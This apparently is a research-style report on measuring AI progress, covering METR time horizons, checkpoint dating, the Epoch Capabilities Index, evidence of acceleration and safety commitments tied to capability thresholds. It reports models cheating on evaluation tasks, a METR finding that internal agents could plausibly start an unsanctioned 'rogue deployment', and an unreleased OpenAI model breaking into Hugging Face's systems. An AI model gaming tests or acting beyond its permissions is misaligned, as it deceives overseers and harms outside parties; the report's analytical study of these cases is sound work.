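METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, a gap that would take about 20 months to cover on METR's 131-day trend. Depending on which figure is used, the same model could seem slightly behind Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon dates from February, or more than a year ahead of it. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of roughly 24 hours for June, and both published intervals include that value.

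A small example shows why the figures vary so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 0.6, curves through these three rates give 50% horizons of about 2, 8 and 33 hours.

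Each rule depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the model had worked honestly. Counting cheating as failure means assuming that the model would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it sometimes takes a shortcut on work it could have done. Counting cheating as success means assuming that it would always have succeeded. Leaving the runs out is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

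The standard rule is the most defensible for a main estimate, since it credits only work that the model demonstrably did. For a safety decision, it errs in the wrong direction because it can make a capable model look weak. If newer models cheat more, counting every case as a failure will also make progress seem slower, while cheating that reviewers miss will make it seem faster. METR's monitor caught 95% of known examples in 2025, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it would catch methods nobody had seen before.

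METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a direct measurement has failed, but it means the judgement isn't independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. Clearer instructions and repaired tasks might therefore lead models to attempt tasks without cheating, which would supply data that are now missing. Evaluators would also need to retest earlier models on the repaired tasks, or the trend would combine results from two different tests.

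## Does it matter which version of a model is tested, and when?

Each point on a capability trend pairs one version of a model with one date, and evaluators have to choose both. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and may keep improving it after they announce it. The date can be the end of training, the first use inside the company, the day of the test or the public release. Choosing a different version or date for one model usually changes the estimated doubling time by less than a month, but it can matter much more to a decision that depends on the newest model.

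### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, with the same token budget, and reported the results about a month apart. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the earlier version, which completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished that range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The earlier version never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary computer networks, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

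The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was a later version of the same model, not a new release. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic also gave it to the partner organisations that had access to Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change AISI's estimates of the frontier just as new releases can.

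The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few attempts. If both versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. If the earlier version also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the newer one would get all three successes there by chance about 10% of the time. The newer version did better on both ranges, which makes a real improvement likely. These results can't show how much the time horizon grew, because AISI doesn't calculate horizons from its ranges and its main suite was already close to saturation.

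Mythos Preview is a single model with several possible dates. Anthropic's dates come from its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. The date of AISI's second report comes from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff |
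| March | METR tests an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives access to selected partners |
| 8 May | METR adds the early version to its results page |
| 13 May | AISI reports results for the newer checkpoint |

The first and last dates are 78 days apart. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by nearly half in that time, so dating a model to February instead of May makes it look almost 50% further above the trend. That difference would not overturn AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was far above its trend, but it could easily determine whether a more ordinary model counts as ahead of schedule.

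Even the release date is unclear for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. An analyst who counted only public releases would have no date for it.

### Several versions behind one set of results

METR ran its test in a limited window in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR labels the result "early" on its page, so readers can tell that the estimate of at least 16 hours is for a version from before the announcement. A chart that dated the result 7 April would pair an early version with a later date and make progress look slightly slower than it was.

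Anthropic also used different versions for different tests. Most results in its system card come from the final snapshot, with safeguards in place. For automated tests of biological and chemical risk, it tested several snapshots, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Trials with human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier snapshot and used the automated tests to check that its abilities were comparable. Outside testers who assessed the model's ability to do AI research also used an early snapshot, and they didn't have time to run all the experiments they wanted.

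Reporting the highest score makes sense for a safety assessment, which aims to find the upper limit of what the model can do. But it distorts a trend if the number of snapshots varies. The best of ten noisy scores is usually higher than the best of two, so a developer that tests more snapshots of each new model than of the last one will seem to improve faster than it does.

### How much the doubling time changes

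The table below shows how large these effects are in the earlier example of eight evenly spaced models over 18 months, with a true doubling time of 4.7 months. Each row changes only what it lists.

| Change to the data | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|
| Date the last model two months earlier | 4.4 months |
| Date every model two months earlier | 4.7 months |
| Use a later checkpoint of the last model, with twice the horizon | 4.1 months |
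| Use that checkpoint, but date it one month later | 4.2 months |
| Use a later version of the first model, with twice the horizon | 5.5 months |

These effects are smaller than the effect of a single model far above the trend. A final model at four times the trend value shortened the estimated doubling time to 3.6 months. Misdating every model by the same amount doesn't change the slope, so dating models consistently matters more than which date is used.

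The last row shows what can happen when evaluators test a later version of an old model but plot it at the original release date, as AISI sometimes did. Doing the same with the newest model has the opposite effect.

Dates matter much more when a slope depends on a short period. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It compares the trend's slope before and after a break, and tries the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on the increase in score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which were announced 61 days apart. Dating Mythos Preview by its first internal use but Opus 4.6 by its public release would shrink the gap to 19 days and more than triple the later slope. That comparison would be unfair,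 because Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too.

The newest point also affects forecasts of how much time is left. A dangerous level of capability three doublings above the last model in the example would leave a developer about 14 months to prepare, as calculated earlier. If a later checkpoint doubles the last model's horizon, only two doublings remain and the estimated doubling time falls to 4.1 months, which leaves about 8 months. The time to prepare falls by more than 40% even though the doubling time falls by only 13%, mostly because the forecast now starts from a longer horizon.

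### Models that only the developers can use

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 23% in six weeks. The lag was at least that long, since the model existed in some form before Anthropic let its staff use it widely.

A constant lag between internal use and release leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, but a growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. If the lag in the eight-model example grew steadily from zero for the first model to two months for the last, the doubling time would still be 4.7 months when calculated from release dates, but 4.2 months when calculated from the dates of first internal use. If companies started to release models sooner after finishing them, public models would seem to improve faster than internal ones.

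For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without waiting for their release. The report concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A model can pose this risk only after staff give it access to the company's systems, which may be well before its public release. METR therefore considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at release.

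Periodic assessments need a date as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, they would have grown by about 70% in that time.

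### Which models belong on the trend

Evaluators usually fit the trend line only to models that set a new record. AISI uses the most capable models at any given time, and Anthropic ignores models that do not advance its frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the default in earlier analyses by Epoch and METR. The rule is suited to measuring how quickly the best available ability is growing. A line through every model would also include small, cheap models that their developers never meant to lead the field.

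The rule can still bias the slope. When results are noisy, a model is more likely to set a record if its horizon is overestimated, and the average overestimate among record-setters grows as more models compete. Suppose the number of equally good models competing for each record in the example rises steadily from two to eight, and the typical error is half a doubling. The average overestimate then grows by about 0.4 doublings over the 18 months, which shortens the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to about 4.2.

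A line through records also can't show that progress has stopped, because a stall produces no new points. If nobody beats the last model in the example for six months, the estimate stays at 4.7 months. Epoch AI also tried carrying the best result forward each day until a better model appears. Applied to the example with the six-month stall, this method gives a doubling time of about 5.2 months.

Carrying results forward can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. If a company switches from releasing a model every six months to every two, the average age of its newest model falls from three months to one. Its public models catch up with its internal ones, and for a while they seem to improve faster. Epoch AI therefore tried drawing straight lines between consecutive records. As a fourth method, it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.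 Its main conclusions were the same under all four methods, so the choice probably matters little for long trends with many models, though it can matter more for the last few points.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and on Anthropic's index Opus 4.7 was close to the older, slower trend. A line through record-setting models leaves it out because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. But Opus 4.7 was generally available and Mythos Preview was not, so a trend for models that anyone can use should include Opus 4.7 and leave out Mythos Preview. The two trends would differ considerably for April 2026.

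Analysts also have to decide whose models to include. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's released and unreleased models and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A company's trend can steepen because it is catching up with its rivals or pulling ahead of them, even if the field as a whole is speeding up less.

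Access and staff time further limit which models are tested. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and METR has to set up access controls and fix problems with unfamiliar software before it can start. Skipping models at random only makes the estimate less precise. But if evaluators with limited time prioritize new models that already look unusually capable, the recent results will include too many models above the trend, and the slope will be too steep. Testing early versions in a short window tends to flatten the slope, because evaluators have less opportunity to elicit the model's full capabilities.

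### A consistent dating rule

The best date depends on what the trend is for. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares release dates to estimate how long defenders have before attackers can download models as capable as today's best. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well on the cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Release dates suit this purpose because attackers can only download a model once its developer publishes it. For risks inside a company, the date of first internal use is more relevant. The date training ended is closest to the technical progress itself, but developers rarely publish it, and it is hard to define if they keep training a model after its launch.

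Evaluators should use the same rule to date every model on a trend line. For a public trend, the date could be the first day anyone outside the company could use the tested version, apart from people testing it for the developer. Each point would need a label with the exact version and the test date. A later checkpoint would be added as a new point with its own date, without replacing the old result. If evaluators return to an older model, they should test the original version or label the result as coming from a later one.

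Evaluators could also decide which models to test before seeing any results, and list the leading models they skipped. If developers share the dates when they first used models internally, evaluators could refit the trend line to those dates to see whether the lag between internal use and release is growing. Under such a rule, AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview would appear as separate points about a month apart, and METR's early version would appear only on a trend for internal models.

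## Has progress really sped up, or only the measurement?

In both METR's and Lyptus Research's data, the doubling time is shorter for recent models than for the whole period since 2019. New tasks, larger token budgets and different dating rules can shorten an estimate, but progress may also have sped up. The main explanations imply different results for later models and for other measures of AI ability.

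| Explanation | Prediction for later models | Prediction for other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | They stay on the steeper line | Most speed up at about the same time |
| One-time step, from reasoning models or a larger training run | They return to the old slope, from a higher level | Most jump at about the same time |
| Growth that was always faster than exponential | The doubling time keeps shortening gradually | None has a clear break |
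| Artefact of tests or tuning | They improve mainly on tasks like those in the tests | Tasks that developers don't train for show no speed-up |

These explanations can be true together. Better training methods could speed up progress in programming for years and do little for other work.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

Because a capability index draws on many benchmarks, it offers a partial check on trends from a single suite. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index of nearly 40 benchmarks as a way to spot changes in the pace of progress. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that

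score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve METR uses. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once, without using release dates or task lengths.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model Z scores 60% on a hard one, and model Y scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, Y's scores put the hard benchmark 3.6 units above the easy one, which places Z 4.0 units above X. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The published index sets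 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Like other capability scales, it doesn't have equal units.

An index saturates less easily than a single suite because its makers can add harder benchmarks without retesting every old model. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) announced seven more benchmarks for ECI. But the top of the scale is still uncertain, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

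Flaws in the benchmarks also affect ECI. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, some contain wrong answers, and many of the scores come from outside testers who used different scaffolds. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A single number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

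### A line, a break or a curve

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change of pace across the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. Two connected lines fit these records best when they meet in April 2024. The record score rises by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for each adjustable number it uses:

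BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of adjustable values, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve. A lower result is better. Epoch AI compared the bend only with a single straight line. The table also includes two other fits to the same 17 scores and extends all four fits into the future.

| Fit | k | BIC | ECI record in November 2026 | ECI record in November 2027 |
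|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 50.4 | 162 | 173 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 48.6 | 172 | 192 |
| Two lines that meet in April 2024 | 4 | 47.0 | 170 | 185 |
| Separate lines for models before and after reasoning | 4 | 46.3 | 167 | 181 |

Raising e to half the difference between two models' BIC values gives rough odds for one model over the other. The odds favour the April break over the straight line by 5.7 to 1, but over the quadratic curve by only about 2 to 1. Even 2 to 1 may overstate the evidence for the break, because BIC counts the break's date as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI searched 5,000 candidate dates to find it.

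With only a few data points, a break in the trend can rarely be told from a curve, because the two are so alike. Over the four years of data, the broken line and the quadratic are never more than about 1.6 points apart, while a typical model lies about 3 points from either. When extended to November 2027, however, the three fits that bend upwards differ by 11 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace.

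The fit with separate lines tests whether the change was only a one-time step. In it, the index jumps by nearly 5 points in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The slope also rises, from 8.3 points a year to 13.5, which a one-time step would not explain. The 95% intervals for the two slopes, 5.2 to 11.4 and 10.5 to 16.5, barely overlap, so the index probably also began climbing faster.

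Reasoning models could be the cause of the break, even though its estimated date of April 2024 is before they came out. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, which also ends just before their release. But this method forces the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump makes the estimated break too early. The separate lines in the table, extended towards each other, cross in October 2023, 11 months before the jump. With the lines forced to meet, a jump in September 2024 would produce an estimated break in about April 2024.

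METR's time horizons also show a speed-up, though analysts date it differently. An independent analyst fitted two lines to METR's record-setting models, then repeated the fit thousands of times, removing a random fifth of the points each time. Two lines usually scored better than one on BIC. The median break was in April 2024, half of the breaks were between February and May, and a few were as early as the start of 2023. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data has a smaller speed-up, of 40%, starting in October 2024. The independent analyst noted that several models on the faster trend don't reason step by step before answering, which suggests that some other change in training had already begun to help.

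Searching for breaks also produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which capabilities suddenly grew twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, an alarm should raise that to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. On the historical data available in late 2025, the method estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the team's twofold threshold.

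### Judging the curves by prediction

Epoch AI took a more demanding approach in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted each candidate curve to the early part of a data series and measured how far the curve missed later models, then repeated the process, adding one observation to the early part each time. Before comparing the results, Epoch AI chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion. This method doesn't favor a flexible curve that fits old data closely but predicts new data badly.

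The candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line in that series already means exponential growth.

| Series | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Strong evidence of acceleration |
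| METR's 50% horizon, on a log scale | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| An index built from several mathematics benchmarks | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| An index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning code | No sign of acceleration; one straight line predicted best |

Across the three series that sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the other curves did nearly as well on individual series, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It tested each ranking by dropping one observation or a block of observations at a time and counting how often a different curve predicted best.

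Crediting the speed-up to "reasoning models" is also imprecise, because developers made two changes within a few months. They began to use more computing power when models answer questions, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it gets. The data don't show how much each change contributed. Reinforcement learning should help most where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and the three series that sped up come mostly from those fields.

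WeirdML V2 fits that account, although it is also a coding test. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which developers have recently trained them. Epoch AI offers this difference as one possible reason for the steady trend. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

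The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent experiments, because they cover many of the same models and because ECI-type capability scores predict METR's horizons well (Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale). *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the scales used to measure AI ability, argues from this agreement that the 2024 speed-up on both ECI and METR's scale could come from a shared fault in measurement, since researchers design benchmarks with existing models in mind. The objection is reasonable, but a shared fault would have to appear at about the same time in METR's timed tasks and in ordinary mathematics scores. Faster progress on checkable problems is a simpler explanation for both.

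### Was Claude Mythos Preview on trend?

The 2024 change can't explain a further speed-up in 2026. Much of the argument about that speed-up concerns Claude Mythos Preview. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outside analysts estimated the model's ECI score at about 161, which was on trend, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months.

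The estimated score of 161 is a small test of the fits above, which use no data after 2025. For April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, the straight line predicts 155, and the three fits that bend upwards predict 159 or 160. The estimate therefore supports the faster trend that began in 2024 but not a second acceleration. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high.

Both readings start from the same Anthropic scores, as a commenter pointed out under Todd's article. The outside analysts converted those scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. On a chart of Anthropic's models alone, the jump looks large partly because Anthropic had been behind its rivals on ECI. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model it used as the breakpoint.

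Todd expected METR's results to help answer this question. He used the usual relationship between horizons and Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six hours. METR's later estimate for an early version was too imprecise to settle the question, because its interval includes both Todd's 40 hours and the horizon expected from METR's trend since 2023.

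He considered four causes for the jump: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate, so a larger training run would bring future gains forward without changing the long-run slope.

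AISI's cyber results are stronger evidence of something new, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from different companies and both were far above AISI's trend. But the results show a jump in only one field, and the test suite has few tasks hard enough to measure it. METR's November estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is less independent than it may seem because, according to Globaia, the estimate's benchmark trend also uses Anthropic's version of ECI.

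### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Revenue avoids many of the problems with tests, because customers pay for work they find useful. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

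Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's own growth rate has changed. Capability trends can speed up in the same way if a fast-improving company overtakes the others. Anthropic's revenue did grow faster than its own trend in the first quarter of 2026, at an annualised rate of 81-fold, but Todd doubted that the company could find enough computing power to keep up that pace.

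Todd also looked at whether AI was speeding up AI research. In an informal survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Todd thought 1.6-fold was more likely, partly because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate such gains. Since research also needs computing power, he reckoned that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is too little to compress six months of progress into two.

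The price of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% annually. More capable AI could have caused this by increasing demand, but so could the sudden popularity of a few coding products.

In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview's release, according to Epoch AI. This count doesn't depend on how a benchmark was designed, and it is good evidence that AI's practical effect had grown. But it reflects how many people used AI to search for flaws as well as how capable the models were, so it is poor evidence about the shape of the capability trend.

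### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's evidence points towards steadier progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

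Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts can be true. AI could contribute a growing share of the improvement while other sources of progress become harder to exploit, so the overall pace stays the same. A faster release schedule, which the same article links to AI's help, can deliver the same progress in smaller steps. The October report is better evidence on pace because it includes a measurement, though the company made it itself. The November interview is mainly evidence about causes, and it may reflect work done after the report.

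One company's jump is weak evidence about the whole field. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on an outside index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google had released over seven months earlier. That gain would look like a dramatic acceleration on a chart of Google's largest models, but Argon only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was 12 points ahead of Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash.

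### Which claims rest on more than one measure

The best-supported claim is that progress in programming and mathematics sped up at some point in 2024. ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch AI's mathematics index all support this under different statistical methods, and errors in METR's task lengths could not affect the other two. A speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times is a fair summary. Reasoning models and the training behind them are the most likely cause. There is no comparable evidence that the same speed-up occurred in work that programs can't easily check, and results from WeirdML V2 suggest that it didn't occur in some kinds of coding either.

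The evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is narrower. Cyber skills jumped in models from two companies, and Anthropic's models improved unusually fast on the company's own index. The estimated ECI score for Mythos Preview fits the faster trend that began in 2024. Google DeepMind reported steady growth on its own index, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. The revenue figures reflect both faster growth and a change in market share. The claim that growth was always faster than exponential depends mostly on the choice of curve, since a broken line fits the same points about as well.

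Even the 2024 speed-up may not last. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of their budgets, but not once it is most of them. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then returned to the old pace of doubling every seven months, models would remain two years ahead of the old trend, with horizons about 11 times as long.

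## Which safety commitments depend on the speed of progress?

Most safety commitments take effect when a model reaches a stated level of ability, and a company can apply them without knowing the doubling time. The doubling time matters more for deciding how often to test and how soon safeguards must be ready. A few rules depend on the pace of progress itself, and measuring that pace with a new task suite or from a new start date could be enough to trigger one.

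### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have particular safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays releasing the model or developing it further.

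His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The promise takes effect when a model reaches what he calls a tripwire, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it.

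The "if" part is a capability threshold, an ability chosen in advance at which a developer or regulator considers extra safety measures necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts this with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

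Risk thresholds address the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Faster progress can weaken the link between a capability threshold and the risk it is meant to limit. The risk from a hacking ability depends partly on how well defended the targets are. If the ability arrives two years early, defenders have two fewer years to prepare. A threshold that would have kept risk acceptable on the old trend may then be too high, even if evaluators measure the model perfectly.

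Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and European law now contain rules that depend on the speed of progress in different ways.

| What the rule uses | Example | Effect of a revised doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A level of ability | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | None on the trigger, but the time to prepare changes |
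| Training compute | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | None on the trigger, but it may cover the wrong models |
| A pace of progress | Google DeepMind's level for accelerated AI research | The trigger itself can change |
| The abilities of rival models | Escape clauses | None if every company speeds up equally |
| Compute growth since the last test | Anthropic's 2023 testing rule | Little, as long as compute tracks ability |
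| A forecast | Alert thresholds, EU estimates of dates | The schedule changes |

### Rules based on a level of ability

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach a Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release them.

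OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra met it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

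That decision depended on what Astra could already do, so it didn't matter whether cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months or every 4.7. One advantage of if-then commitments is that they don't depend on the doubling time. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents them as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities very soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive. Companies add safeguards when the abilities appear, and until then they pay for little more than testing.

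The trigger does depend on measuring the capability level correctly. The best models' 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was about 2 hours with its usual token budget and 14 hours with a larger one, so a rule that takes effect at 8 hours would apply only if the models were tested with the larger budget. METR's method of scoring cheating would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a 24-hour threshold.

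An underestimate of this kind contributed to an incident at OpenAI in 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A better trend estimate might have made OpenAI more suspicious, but it would still have needed a better test of that particular model.

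A revised doubling time also changes how long a company may have to hold back a model to keep its promise. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build, and the threshold is two doublings above today's best model. If horizons double every 8 months, models reach the threshold in 16 months, and the safeguards are ready four months early. If they double every 4.7 months, models reach it in 9.4 months, and the company has to hold its model back for 2.6 months or break its promise.

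In August, according to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest frontier training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs.

At the same time, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. On 28 September, nearly four weeks after classing Astra as Critical, the company was still working on rules for safety documentation during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have such documentation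 before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule that covered every frontier run would not need an estimate of doubling time or a capability test, although someone would still have to decide which runs count as frontier.

### Rules based on training compute

Training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, is much easier to measure than ability. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold ten times higher and required developers to notify the government.

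OpenAI covers its duties under the AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, that framework depends on legal compute thresholds.

A threshold based on the number of operations used in training stays the same when estimates of the doubling time are revised. But faster progress can mean that it no longer covers the models it was meant to. If developers learn to train more efficiently, a model below the threshold can become as capable as older models above it. Using more computing power to run a model has a similar effect. By MIRI's estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold, could perform as well as one trained with 10²⁵ if the user paid for the extra computing.

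For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. A company can use them to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, but should not use them to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

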